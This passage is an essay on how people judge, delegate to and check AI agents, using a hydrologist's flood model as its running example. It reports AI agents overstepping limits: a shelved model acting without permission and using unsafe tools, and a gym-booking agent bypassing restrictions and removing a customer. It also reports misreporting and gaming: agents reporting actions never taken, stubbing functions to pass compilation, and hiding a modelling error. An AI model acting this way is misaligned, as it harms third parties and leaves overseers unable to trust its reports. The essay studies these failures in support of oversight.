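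Similarly, the pasteurisation work in *Trust in automation. Part II. Experimental studies of trust and human intervention* (Muir and Moray, 1996) found that operators based their trust mainly on how competent they thought the automation was. Any sign of incompetence lowered their trust, even a fault that did not affect the output. *Revisiting human-machine trust* (Lee, Yamani and colleagues, 2021) repeated the study with undergraduates and did not confirm all of its findings. Dependability best predicted overall trust, whereas in the original account trust started from faith.

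People react to more than how often the machine is right. Yang and colleagues had 75 adults pick which of two pictures they had seen before. On each of 40 trials, participants answered alone, saw an automated aid's recommendation, answered again, learned whether their final answer was right, and rated their trust in the aid. The aid was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, depending on the group.

The aid's failures changed trust more than its successes did. A failure also lowered trust more when the participant's final answer was wrong, although the aid's mistake was the same either way. When the aid was right, trust rose more if the participant had first answered incorrectly without it. When the aid was wrong, trust fell somewhat more if the participant had first answered correctly, but that result was marginal.

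Some of this is sensible. If the agent gets a street wrong that the hydrologist would have got right, she learns something about which of them should do streets of that kind. But this doesn't show that the agent makes more mistakes than she thought, and she would be wrong to lower her opinion of it further because the mistake happened to reach the draft map.

How a machine works can affect people's trust in it separately from its results. In Dekarske and colleagues' experiment, 80 people searched a hidden grid for odd-looking circles alongside automated searchers. One searcher swept row by row, while another went straight to each target along a path that looked almost random. The team's earlier analysis found that people gave higher trust ratings to searchers whose strategy was easier to follow. An agent that adjusts one street type at a time, from the river outwards, may likewise seem more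 competent than one that adjusts them all at once, even if the second gets better values.

### Misjudging one's own ability

In Patton's experiment, students' self-confidence did not follow their performance. Half of the sessions used package codes made of similar letters, which were harder to match. In those sessions, accuracy fell from 93% to 81% at matching and from 63% to 57% at dispatching trucks. Students noticed the extra workload, but their average confidence in dispatching trucks by hand did not differ significantly between the easy sessions (6.55 out of 10) and the hard ones (6.33), and they were no more likely to turn on the alert. Patton also cites two older studies in which people who did worse by hand did not use automation more.

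A hydrologist must judge which streets she would do better than the agent, which is harder than rating her general skill. Fügener, Grahl and colleagues tested this kind of judgment in *Cognitive Challenges in Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration* (2022), where people and an AI system classified images. Either the AI passed images to a person when it was unsure, or the person decided which images to pass to the AI. When the AI delegated, the pair beat the AI alone, even if the person was not very good at the task. There was no such benefit when the person delegated.

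Participants appeared to value the AI's help and followed a reasonable strategy of handing over the images they found hard, so reluctance to use it did not explain the difference. They failed because they did not know which images they were likely to get wrong. Fügener and colleagues call this a lack of metaknowledge, and consider it harder to overcome than distrust because people are not aware of it.

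The hydrologist can do worse by keeping the stretches of street that feel familiar than by handing over everything. Suppose the town has 100 stretches, and the agent would choose a sound roughness for 85 of them and the hydrologist for 75, including 10 of the 15 the agent would get wrong. If she kept only those 10, the pair would get 95 right. If she instead keeps 25 because they feel familiar, and familiarity has nothing to do with who is right, the pair can expect to get about 82 or 83 right, fewer than the 85 the agent would get alone.

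*A Task-Driven Human-AI Collaboration* (Afroogh, Varshney and D'Cruz, 2025) cites a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments by Vaccaro and colleagues, which compared each human-AI pair with whichever of the two did better alone. On average, the pairs did worse than the better party by 0.23 standard deviations. The pair outperformed the person by 0.46 standard deviations when the person was better alone, but did worse than the AI by 0.54 when the AI was better alone.

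We would expect that pattern if people can tell good advice from bad mainly when they are good at the task themselves. The averages cannot confirm this explanation, and the standard is demanding, since pairs usually did beat people working alone. The experiments also predate today's agents. But as machines get better at a task, more people will make the result worse by joining in, and they may not learn this from their own experience.

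### Carrying trust from one task to another

The hydrologist has never seen this agent fit roughness values, so she has to judge it by its other work. Soh and colleagues studied how people make such judgments in *Multi-task trust transfer for human-robot interaction* (2020), using a household robot and a simulated car that drove and parked itself. People watched the machine do some tasks and rated how much they would trust it with others. Their trust carried over most between tasks that seemed similar, and the difficulty of the tasks also mattered. Models that let trust vary by task predicted the ratings better than models with a single level of trust.

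Transfer of this kind is reasonable when the tasks draw on the same abilities. A robot that can lift a full glass can probably lift an empty one. But people tend to judge which tasks are harder from their own experience, and an AI agent may find different tasks hard. The flood agent might take an hour to write a working two-dimensional solver that would take the hydrologist weeks, and then treat a gravel yard as asphalt because the two look alike in the aerial photograph. If she reasons that anything able to write a solver can tell gravel from asphalt, she is assuming that the agent finds the same tasks hard as people do.

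She may make the same mistake about herself. Years of fitting one-dimensional river models could make her confident in her judgment about streets, even though the old model didn't include any.

### Whether harder tasks make people rely more

In at least one kind of task, people rely more on a machine as the work gets harder. Bogert, Schecter and Watson (2021), in *Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence as a task becomes more difficult*, asked participants to estimate how many people were in a photograph, then showed them advice attributed to either an algorithm or a crowd of other people. As the photographs got harder, participants gave more weight to the algorithm's advice relative to the crowd's.

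Patton's first experiment found no such effect. About 60% of students turned on the alert at one level of difficulty and 55% at the other, not a significant difference. However, the harder sessions mainly changed the package task, and the alert helped only with the trucks. In a second experiment, participants identified hostile ships at four levels of difficulty, and their use of the automation differed between the easiest and the hardest. In a third, participants' use of the automation was related to how demanding they felt the task was.

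Two differences between the studies could reconcile these results. The first is how people get the machine's advice. Patton notes that studies that always display the advice tend to find more reliance on harder tasks, while studies that let people choose whether to switch the machine on often do not. Using a number already on the screen is easier than deciding that one needs help. The second difference is whether people notice that the task is hard. People who look at a photograph of a packed square know they haven't counted the crowd exactly, whereas Patton's students thought they were dispatching trucks about as well as before.

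None of these tasks was conceptually complex. Counting a thousand people in a photograph takes more work than counting twenty, but the question is the same and has one right answer. Similar-looking codes are harder to compare, but it is still clear what counts as a match. So the experiments give some evidence on whether the hydrologist will let the agent fit several thousand values, but hardly any on whether she will let it choose which flood the wall should withstand.

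Afroogh and colleagues propose that the lead should shift from the AI to the person as work becomes more complex. When work is both complex and risky, they want the person to decide and the AI to act as a critic. They also cite a 2019 study in which people typically preferred to let an AI start unfamiliar tasks while keeping control of the work and the final decision. If people come to rely more on machines for conceptually hard work, they will be doing the opposite of what Afroogh and colleagues advise.

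There is good reason to resist that move, because struggling to choose a test for the model lowers the hydrologist's confidence in herself, which makes the agent seem better by comparison even if she has learned nothing about it. She can make up for this on a laborious task by checking a few of the agent's answers, but when choosing a test she has no answers to check against, so only her opinion of her own judgement has changed.

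### Testing ability before the handover

People usually learn what a machine can do from the cases that happen to come up in their work. Robert Hoffman and colleagues recommend "active exploration for trusting", in which the person deliberately tests the machine to find the limits of its competence instead of waiting for it to fail on a job that matters. Easy tests are of little use, because the hydrologist who sees the agent succeed on simple streets learns nothing about the ones where she and the agent might differ.

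Published measurements can help people judge the limits of a machine's ability, if they use the figures for the level of reliability they need. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, reports time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In 2026, METR evaluated Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, and found a time horizon of at least 16 hours at 50% success but only about 3 hours at 80%. METR warns that its current tasks cannot reliably measure anything above 16 hours.

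Both figures describe the same model, and its horizon is shorter still for a job that needs more than 80% reliability. METR fits an S-shaped curve relating success to the logarithm of task length. Extending a curve of that shape through 50% at 16 hours and 80% at 3 hours gives about half an hour at 95% and under four minutes at 99%. The last two numbers are extrapolations and could be well off, but they show how quickly the horizon shrinks as the required reliability rises. All these figures concern mostly software tasks that a program can score, which are better defined than work in a flooded town.

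The hydrologist needs more reliability from the machine when she is less likely to notice its failures. If the solver crashes, she sees it and loses an hour, so a 50% chance of success on a long task may be acceptable. A wrong roughness value that still matches the high-water marks could go unnoticed and end up in the council's map, so she wants a success rate far above 80% where that kind of error is possible.

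Before Thursday, she can use her own model to test how well the agent fits street roughness. She picks plausible values for each type of surface, runs the model, and notes the computed water levels at the places where the old flood left marks. Then she gives the agent only those levels and asks it to recover the values. Because she chose the values, she knows the right answer, which she never will for the real flood. She can then add difficulties that the real problem might have.

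| Change to the test | What a competent agent would do | What a failure would mean for the handover |
|---|---|---|
| None | Recover values close to the ones she chose | Keep the fitting, or hand over only the running of the model |
| Remove most of the marks | Report that several sets of values fit equally well | Ask for a range of values and never a single best fit |
| Raise one mark by half a metre, like a surveying slip | Single out the mark as doubtful | Check the marks herself before the agent uses them |
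| Make the buildings block too much water | Warn that only unusually smooth streets give a match | Settle the buildings first and set limits on roughness |

She should do two or three of the tests herself before she looks at the agent's answers, and write down beforehand how close she expects to get. Her results are recent evidence of her skill, and the gap between her forecast and her score shows how far she can trust her confidence. Experts may get more work out of each instruction, as the data on Claude Code sessions suggested, but an expert can't tell from that which parts of the work she still does better than the agent.

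A few successes are weak evidence of the agent's ability. If it passes ten tests in a row, its true success rate on tests like these could still be as low as 74%, at the usual 95% confidence level. To rule out a rate below 95% with the same confidence, she would need 59 passes without a failure. That would be impractical if each test took her an afternoon, but a short script can generate sixty sets of values, and the tests can run overnight. The success rate would apply only to problems like those in the script, and it wouldn't show whether the agent shares her aim.

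Suppose the agent recovers the values in 57 of the 60 plain tests, and all three failures involve gravel. Whenever she makes the buildings block too much water, it smooths the streets to compensate, without warning her. In her own three attempts, she is slower and no more accurate, except on gravel. She can then hand the paved streets to the agent, within limits she sets after the buildings are settled, and do the gravel yards herself.

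## Judging whether it shares your aim and respects its limits

In the overnight tests, the agent smoothed the streets to compensate for an error in the buildings, and it didn't warn the hydrologist. This has little to do with skill. If the agent were poor at fitting, she could give it less of the fitting to do. An able agent that covers up an error is a harder problem, and what she should do depends on the cause.

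The agent may have the wrong objective and be trying only to match the high-water marks closely, whether or not the model holds up in a larger flood. Or it may have misread her, taking "fit the model" to mean that she cared only about the match. An agent can also understand the goal and reach it by means she has not allowed. Her test could not detect that failure, because she had set no limit on how smooth a street could be.

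A clearer instruction usually corrects a misunderstanding. If she writes "tell me when a good match needs implausible streets", and the agent then also warns her about an implausible riverbed, it had probably misunderstood her before. If it keeps the streets plausible but distorts the riverbed without telling her, it is probably still working towards the match. If the problem is that the agent uses unauthorised means, it needs firmer limits, because explaining the goal again won't help. The agent's objective here is whatever result its choices consistently favour, whether or not it has wishes like a person's.

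### Capability and intention in decisions to delegate

Xie, Bodala and colleagues, in *Robot Capability and Intention in Trust-based Decisions across Tasks* (2019), tested whether people weigh a machine's aims separately from its ability. They recruited 400 people online for a game in which a drone searched for targets. In each round, the player either let the drone choose between two locations or gave up points to choose for it. The drone had either high or low capability, and was either cautious or a risk-taker that favoured locations with more targets despite bad weather. Each player met one of these four types. In rain, the high-capability drones succeeded 83% of the time and the low-capability ones never did. The researchers told half the players that they were paired with a robot and the other half that another person was steering the drone, although the same software made the choices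 for both groups.

Players saw the outcomes of five rounds of searching, then made the same decision in two new tasks without seeing outcomes. Mapping needed the same skill in bad weather but replaced the choice between risk and reward with one between coverage and accuracy. Fire-fighting kept the original choice but needed a new skill. Throughout, players rated the drone's capability, its tendency to take risks (which the study calls its intention) and their overall trust.

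In the robot group, both ratings predicted trust. With everything on a scale from 0 to 1, the fitted model was:

Trust = 0.21 + 0.42 × Capability + 0.18 × Intention

The decision to delegate followed a different pattern, because it depended on what the player wanted:

Log-odds of delegating = 1.36 + 0.94 × Capability − 1.80 × Intention + 2.46 × Residual trust − 2.35 × Preference + 3.99 × Preference × Intention

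Residual trust is whatever trust the two ratings did not account for. Preference is 1 for a player who would have picked the riskier location (or, in mapping, the more accurate map) and 0 otherwise. For a player who preferred safety, a stronger taste for risk in the drone lowered the odds of delegating. For one who preferred risk it raised them, since 3.99 − 1.80 is 2.19. Putting middling capability (0.5) and no residual trust into the equation gives these chances of delegating:

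| Player's own preference | Drone seems cautious (0.2) | Drone seems bold (0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| Safer option | 81% | 60% |
| Riskier option | 48% | 77% |

By comparison, raising the capability rating from 0.2 to 0.8 moves a safety-minded player with a cautious drone only from 77% to 85%.

To see how much each factor contributed, Xie and colleagues removed factors from the model and compared AIC, a measure of fit that penalises extra terms. Removing intention worsened the score by 84 points, removing capability by 39 and removing residual trust by 37. A model with overall trust alone was 82 points worse than the full one. Some of the 84 points may reflect the player's own preference, a strong predictor in its own right, because the gap between AIC and a second published score implies that the model without intention lacked that too. The scores therefore don't establish that intention matters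 twice as much as capability. Players also gave their ratings after choosing, so some may have rated the drone to fit the choice. A taste for risk is also only a small part of what the hydrologist needs to know about an agent's aims.

Still, the players' capability ratings changed slightly less when the new task needed the same skill, and their intention ratings changed slightly less when it offered the same kind of choice.

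Players also relied on cues they should have ignored. Those who thought a person was steering the drone rated its choices as more like their own and reported more trust, though they did not delegate significantly more often. Good results also misled players. The weak but cautious drone often succeeded because it picked easy locations. Of the players who thought a person was steering it, 62.5% afterwards described it as highly capable and only 25% identified it correctly.

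People may not know what influences their decision to rely on a machine. *The role of benevolence in trust of autonomous systems* (Atkinson, 2015) surveyed specialists in autonomous systems. They rated the importance of 28 qualities, then chose in six scenarios whether to rely on a person, a machine or something else. They rated achieving the desired result and not causing harm as most important, but their ratings did not correlate significantly with their choices. It would therefore help the hydrologist to write down what would count as a bad sign before she sees more of the agent's work.

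### What open-ended delegation assumes

Whether the machine shares your aim matters more when you leave more of the task for it to decide. Falcone and Castelfranchi's *Levels of Delegation and Levels of Help for Agents with Adjustable Autonomy* (1999) distinguishes closed delegation, where the client specifies the task completely, from open delegation, where she specifies only a result or an abstract action. For example, "run these scenarios with these settings" is closed, while "make a map the council can rely on" is open. They argue that some openness is unavoidable because the work usually needs local and up-to-date knowledge that the client lacks. A client who specifies only a result leaves the machine to find a plan, and often to choose between several.

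This leaves room for several levels of help. If the hydrologist asks the agent to refit the streets, it gives literal help by refitting them and overhelp by checking the bridges as well. It gives critical help by getting the result she asked for with a different plan. In hyper-critical help, it sets her request aside to serve an interest she had not considered, perhaps rebuilding the buildings because the fit is pointless until they are right. She might be grateful for any of these, but they can also cause conflict. Falcone and Castelfranchi trace such conflicts to changes that disrupt the rest of the client's plan, disagreement about what the new action will achieve, and helpers who were not entitled to change the task.

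Open delegation therefore needs beliefs about more than competence. Castelfranchi and Falcone (2000), in *Trust Is Much More than Subjective Probability*, include the belief that the other party intends to do the task and will persist in it. They multiply the strengths of these beliefs, each between 0 and 1:

Degree of trust = Opportunity × Ability × Willingness, where Willingness = Intention × Persistence

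Opportunity covers outside conditions, such as whether the software is available. When opportunity is 1, an agent with an ability of 0.9 and a willingness of 0.6 gets the same trust score, 0.54, as one with an ability of 0.6 and a willingness of 0.9. Castelfranchi and Falcone argue against treating trust as a single probability because such cases call for different action. The hydrologist could take back the gravel yards from the less able agent, but doing that with the less willing one would achieve nothing.

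The formula treats the beliefs as independent, which is doubtful because someone impressed by an agent's ability may also think well of its aims. More seriously, it covers only whether the agent will do the task, and the 1999 paper expressly leaves aside any goals of the agent's own. In the formula, more persistence always produces more trust, although an agent's readiness to carry on is no evidence that it will stop where it should.

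### Agents that went too far

OpenAI ran into that problem in 2026 with GPT-6.1 Astra, a model meant for complex tasks with little human help. The company had planned to release it in October but shelved it after internal tests. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* (2026), the model had become better at completing complex tasks but worse at staying within users' limits. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* (2026) adds that it sometimes carried on without asking permission, used outside tools when that was unsafe, and failed to report its actions accurately. Rai's *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model fell short in staying within scope and authorisation and in telling the user what work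 it had done.

All three accounts draw on one *Wall Street Journal* report, and none gives a rate for any of this behaviour. They report that OpenAI had made the model less likely to give up on a hard task, and that Jain said it was difficult to keep an agent within its scope while still letting it push through obstacles. So when the flood agent gets past a missing data file, the hydrologist should check where it found the data before counting its persistence as a strength.

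An agent can also overstep its limits on an ordinary errand. In August 2026, The Indian Express described an Australian who asked an agent to help him move up the waiting list for a gym class. The agent bypassed the gym's booking restrictions, reserved classes weeks before bookings opened and removed another customer who was ahead of him. He had not authorised it to use any means necessary. In Falcone and Castelfranchi's terms this was critical help, but their list of conflicts covers only those between client and helper, so it leaves out the customer who lost a place in the queue.

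Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, collected 163,487 posts about AI agents from eight Reddit communities, written between January 2025 and June 2026. They looked for cases where an agent did delegated work in a way its user did not expect, and excluded cases where the agent was simply unable to do the work, such as failing to solve a coding problem. They built a first set of categories by hand from 120 posts, had a language model search larger samples for kinds of failure they had missed, and then used the model to sort the whole collection. When checked against human labels, the model was right about 95% of the failures it flagged but missed about a third of those present. It found 6,623 failures in 4,367 posts, in 23 categories and seven groups.

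| Group of failures | Share of reports | Most common category in the group |
|---|---|---|
| Poor use of time and resources | 29.0% | Runs on after progress has stopped (15.4%) |
| Departing from instructions or plan | 26.8% | Ignores an explicit instruction (13.0%) |
| Misrepresentation | 17.3% | Reports actions it never took (10.3%) |
| Misjudging its authority | 15.7% | Acts on work outside the task (7.5%) |
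| Breaking social norms | 6.8% | Claims more certainty than it has (3.6%) |
| Exposing information | 2.5% | A single category |
| Passing the check but missing the point | 1.9% | A single category |

These categories describe what an agent did, while a wrong objective and a misreading are possible causes. An agent that ignores an instruction may have misunderstood it, been working towards something else, or understood it and gone ahead anyway. Only the last row comes close to identifying a wrong objective. Its small share is not very reassuring, because users can report only what they notice, and they would notice little if an agent with a wrong objective passed the check.

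The shares of Reddit reports don't show how often agents fail, either. Mittal and colleagues also surveyed 73 experienced users, each of whom judged five of the categories. How often a failure appeared on Reddit barely correlated with how many of these users had experienced it (rank correlation 0.03). For example, 1.4% of the reports described agents giving in to the user against the evidence, but 15 of the 17 users who judged that category had experienced it.

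The survey's most worrying result is that users expected more serious failures to be harder to spot, with a rank correlation of −0.61 between severity and ease of noticing. They rated acting on something important without asking, and bypassing a security control, as both serious and hard to notice. These ratings are opinions about written scenarios, and nobody tested whether users would miss the failures.

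### What reveals an agent's aims

The hydrologist would expect a good match with the old high-water marks from an agent working towards a safe town, and equally from one working only towards a match. To tell the two apart, the hydrologist needs evidence that one is more likely to produce than the other.

Suppose she thinks it equally likely that the agent shares her aim or is working only towards a match. If either kind of agent would match the marks 95% of the time, seeing a match doesn't change those odds. A case where a match needs implausibly smooth streets is more informative. If an agent that shared her aim would warn her 80% of the time, and one working only towards a match 20% of the time, a warning makes the odds 4 to 1 that it shares her aim, and silence makes them 4 to 1 against. The percentages are invented, but they show why a single awkward case can be better evidence than fifty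 good maps. Repeated silences in the same test add less evidence than they seem to, since one misreading could explain all of them.

Players in Xie and colleagues' study could tell a bold drone from a cautious one because each location forced a choice between more targets and better odds. The hydrologist can look for similar choices in the agent's past work, in jobs where it had about as much freedom as she is about to give it. She would learn more about its restraint from a job in which it had an email account, a deadline and a reason to write to a council, but still waited for approval, than from one in which it had no account and so couldn't write.

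If no such record exists, she can set up a copy of the project in which the agent cannot finish without using data she has told it to leave alone, and see whether it stops. The agent may behave differently in an obvious test than in real work, so a pass should count for less than the same conduct on a real job. Rai reports that GPT-6.1 Astra showed more deceptive behaviour than its predecessor, so a clean year with one version of a model is weak evidence about the next.

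When an instruction is ambiguous, the content of an agent's questions can show what it thinks the job is. Suppose the hydrologist tells it to use "the latest survey" when there are two, one newer and one more accurate. If the agent asks which would match the marks better, it seems to think the job is to match the marks. Asking whether the map must be right for streets built since the last flood comes closer to her purpose. The agent may also reasonably choose a survey and tell her which one it used, but choosing without telling her is a bad sign. The number of questions reveals much less, because an agent can ask about every file name and never ask what the wall is for.

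She can judge how candid the agent is about failures only if something failed and she can find out about it independently. She might see in the computer's records that three runs crashed overnight, then compare that with the agent's account in the morning. One omission could be an oversight, but if the agent leaves out the runs that went badly and describes the others in detail, she should stop relying on its reports for anything she has not checked, including whether it stayed within its limits.

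People are easily impressed by weaker signs. For Atkinson, similar attitudes strengthen an impression of benevolence but are not enough to justify one. An agent that adopts the hydrologist's vocabulary and says it is worried about the families near the river may seem to share her aim, but an agent working towards the match could write the same message.

### Writing down the authorised scope

In the survey by Mittal and colleagues, changing the instructions was the commonest longer-term remedy, at 36% of those proposed. One participant, after an agent had changed more than he or she wanted, began stating the boundaries explicitly and reviewing every change instead of trusting the agent's summary. The hydrologist can do this before anything goes wrong. Her statement might read:

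> The purpose is to map the streets that the flood I specified would cover, reliably enough for the council to decide where to build the wall. A close match with the last flood is one piece of evidence that the map is reliable. You may choose the roughness of paved streets within the ranges in the project file, run the model on the project computer, and create or change files in the working folder. Ask me before you change the buildings, the gravel yards, the rainfall scenarios or the tests that the model must pass. Ask me before you use any data, account or service that the project file does not list, or pass work to another agent. Do not contact the council or change anything that belongs to someone outside the project, even if it would help you finish. If you cannot finish within these limits, stop and tell me why. An unfinished map is acceptable. Ask me before you do anything I have not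 mentioned. Report every change, every failed run and every value at the edge of its range. This permission ends at six on Wednesday evening.

The opening paragraph helps prevent the misreading her tests suggested, and the sentence about an unfinished map gives the agent a permitted way to fail. Without that sentence, "finish by Wednesday" and "stay within the limits" could conflict, and the agent would have to decide which mattered more.

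Mittal and colleagues recommend that an agent's interface show how it has interpreted a task before it starts, with a dry run for work that is consequential or loosely specified. The hydrologist can get some of the benefit by asking the agent for a short restatement of the task and its first few steps. This should catch a misreading, but it helps much less when the agent has the wrong objective, because the agent may restate her purpose accurately and then do something else.

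However, no list of permissions is complete. The man who wanted a gym class would hardly have thought to forbid removing other customers. Falcone and Castelfranchi's argument supports this point, since a client who didn't know enough to specify the task also won't know enough to foresee every way of doing it badly. Longer lists also have drawbacks. Castelfranchi and Falcone warn that a client who specifies too much wastes the other party's competence and local information, and creates rules that get in the way of a flexible solution.

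The statement partly addresses this by listing what the agent may do and requiring it to ask about anything else. An omission then usually leads to a question instead of an accident. The survey gives some support for accepting the extra questions. On a five-point scale of seriousness, users rated needless requests for permission at 1.93 and the bypassing of security controls at 4.24, though only 14 to 17 people judged each category. The ban on changing anything that belongs to an outsider also covers a whole class of effects, as a similar ban would have done for the gym, so she doesn't have to imagine each action that might cause them.

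Some cases will still be unclear, such as whether the agent may install a missing piece of free software. Falcone and Castelfranchi offer a usable test of implied permission. The helper may act when both sides know that the client would neither oppose the action nor be surprised by it. A person who has worked with the hydrologist for years could apply that test fairly well. A new agent knows much less about what the hydrologist would accept, so it should treat doubt as a reason to ask.

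Better wording cannot help if the agent disregards it, and 13.0% of the failures in the Reddit posts involved an explicit instruction that the agent did not follow. Where a breach would be serious, the hydrologist should make it impossible as far as she can. If the agent has no email account and no access to the council's systems, it is much less likely to send the map early, whatever its objective and however it interprets her sentence. Mittal and colleagues found that users who had experienced a failure leaned towards new instructions and checking by hand, while those who had only imagined one were more likely to propose changing permissions, which is the better remedy for the email account, at least.

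She cannot do the same for decisions she has deliberately handed over. The agent needs some freedom to choose roughness values, and it could keep every value within its range while the values together hide a mistake in the buildings. The agent would not have broken any permission, and she would find the mistake only by examining the model.

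## Checking work that is hard to follow

If the agent's roughness values hide a mistake in the model's buildings, the hydrologist will find it only by looking inside the model, which contains several thousand choices. Checking each one as carefully as if she were making it herself would use up the time she saved by handing over the work. With the council meeting on Thursday, she would probably skip most of them. How far she can rely on the result therefore depends on how much effort it takes to check the work compared with doing it.

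In conceptually complex work, this comparison arguably matters more than the machine's record. Part of the case for that claim is arithmetic.

### A cheap check against a good record

A check is worth making if the loss it prevents, on average, is greater than its cost:

p × d × L > c

Here p is the chance that the result is wrong, d is the chance that the check catches the error, L is the loss if nobody catches it, and c is the effort the check takes. Suppose the agent's result is wrong 5% of the time, the check catches 90% of errors, and an undetected error would be as bad as losing 100 hours of the hydrologist's work. The check is then worth up to 4.5 hours of her time, so she should do it if it takes an hour, but not if it means spending a week redoing the model.

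Now suppose she can switch to an agent that is wrong only 1% of the time. The same check is worth 0.9 hours, less than the hour it takes. If she switches and stops checking, 1% of her results will be wrong. If she keeps the first agent and checks its work, she will miss a tenth of its errors, which leaves 0.5% of all results wrong. In this invented example, the weaker agent with a check lets fewer errors through than the stronger agent alone.

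An agent's track record also depends on earlier checks. A record of 98 correct jobs out of 100 means little unless someone checked the results. An agent might have decided how large a flood the walls of a hundred towns should withstand, and have no known failures only because no large flood has reached any of them yet.

The argument fails when no practical check can catch the error that matters. In that case d is close to zero, and a check is little better than no check. The hydrologist must then rely on the agent's thin record or on expert judgement.

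### When people bother to check

In most earlier experiments, people did not accept fewer wrong answers from an AI system when it explained itself, and in some they accepted more answers, both right and wrong. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argued that one reason was that checking the explanation often took about as much effort as doing the task. For example, someone who has to answer a question about a passage saves little effort by reading an AI's argument about the passage instead.

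In one cost-benefit model, a person can do the task alone, check the AI's answer or accept it unchecked. The person weighs the effort of each strategy against the value of a right answer. An explanation should therefore reduce over-reliance (accepting wrong answers) only if it makes checking much easier.

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this on 731 people in five studies. In the main task, participants had to say which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people had managed alone in pilot tests. Some participants saw only the suggestion. Others also saw a line from the start to the suggested exit, and whenever the AI was wrong, the line passed through a wall.

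| What the researchers changed | Acceptance of wrong answers |
|---|---|
| Medium mazes instead of small ones, with only a suggestion | Higher |
| Added the line in small and medium mazes | No clear difference |
| Added the line in the largest mazes | Lower |
| Gave the path in words ("left, up, right") instead of a line | Higher, and about the same as with no explanation |
| Coloured the line blue after it crossed a wall | Zero, among only 15 people |
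| Paid 50 cents for each correct maze instead of one cent | Lower |

In the payment study, which used new participants, the line again helped in the largest mazes. In the fifth study, people chose between a larger reward without an explanation and a smaller reward with one. They gave up about 19 more credits out of 100 for the line than for the written directions.

These results concern reliance more than trust, because the researchers removed features known to affect trust, such as feedback on the AI's mistakes. They also come from a low-stakes puzzle with one right answer. But they suggest what the hydrologist should ask for. A forty-page memo justifying each roughness value is like the written directions, since she would have to match every paragraph to a street. A map that colours each street with an unusual value is more like the line.

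The line worked partly because anyone could follow it and see whether it led out, regardless of how the AI had found it. It was also perfectly accurate, while real explanations often are not. The blue colouring is even harder to reproduce, because a system that could detect that its route crossed a wall would presumably take another route. However, an independent checker can find the wall without solving the maze.

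### Proofs that a computer can check

Lean plays that role in mathematics. A person or an AI system can write a proof in this programming language, and a computer can then confirm every step. If the proof passes, readers don't have to trust its author on the steps, so the author's record hardly matters. Someone still has to confirm that the statement in Lean is the one they care about.

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts from an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. They came from an evaluation of the model on roughly 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. The company warned that results without a Lean version could contain errors. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* reports that about 42% of the main results had a Lean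 version.

Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the company withdrew three of the manuscripts in less than 24 hours. A wrong sign had invalidated a central argument and a construction that two further manuscripts used. OpenAI also revised 14 others, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Lean would have rejected the faulty step if someone had translated the argument faithfully. Without a translation, a specialist has to read the proof, and few specialists can read many of them. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field. He thought seven were relevant, and only one had a Lean proof.

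Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the manuscripts to be correct or fixable but some to contain errors, possibly serious ones, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). He worries about the more than half of the proofs that lack a Lean version. People can get little more than a forecast like this from a record. Even if he is exactly right about the proportion, a reader who wants to build on one particular manuscript still doesn't know whether it is sound.

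Formally checking a solution can take much less time than finding it. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*, the company said its model took about 88 hours to develop the solution and 17 more to formalise and verify it.

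However, a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge found that the Lean proof does not correspond to the argument in the accompanying paper. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the code contains a real solution, and that OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs. That may satisfy a reader who only wants to know whether the result is true, but the Lean proof does not verify the paper's method for someone who wants to reuse it.

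Lean also can't establish that a result is new or important. In August 2026, OpenAI released ten results from its Astra model with a 249-page manuscript. Quartz (2026) reports that the Lean files contained no "sorry", the word that marks a step without a proof. But experts who studied the manuscript told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them, which they could discover only because they knew the literature.

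### Tests in place of proof

Most work has no equivalent of a Lean proof, but some of it has tests. Bun is a program that runs JavaScript, the main language of web pages, outside a browser. Its developers had written it in a language called Zig, and they kept making mistakes in how they handled memory. Rust, another language, rejects many such mistakes before a program can run. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, describes using Claude agents to translate all 535,496 lines of Zig in 11 days. He estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year.

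The change added more than a million lines, so nobody could read it line by line in that time. Sumner relied on Bun's existing test suite, which was written in a third language and could therefore run on both versions. On one Linux system the suite made about 1.39 million checks. He merged the new code only after every test had passed on every platform. He also had two agents review each change, checked whether they were catching discrepancies, and compared much of the old and new code himself.

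At first, some of the agents met Sumner's targets without doing the work. When told to get the code to compile, they replaced functions that caused errors with empty ones. A compiler checks code quickly, but it can confirm only that the program follows the rules of the language, and an empty function does. Sumner noticed and changed the instructions. The full test suite was a much better check because an empty function would fail any test that needed it to do something.

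Even so, the port introduced 19 known faults that the suite had not exposed, all since fixed. In one, a necessary instruction was inside a debugging check that Rust leaves out of the version users receive, so the program worked for developers and failed for some users. In another, the agent left a temporary value of 64 where the Zig code had used 2,048. This cut the number of long filenames Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, and some real projects were large enough to reach the limit. A comment beside the number marked it as a stand-in, so a search for such comments might have found the fault before users did.

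Sumner works for Anthropic, which makes Claude and bought Bun in 2025, so he has a clear stake in the account he gives. Willison (2026) offers some outside evidence. In July 2026, he found the new version in the copy of Claude Code on his own computer and concluded that the new version was running on millions of devices.

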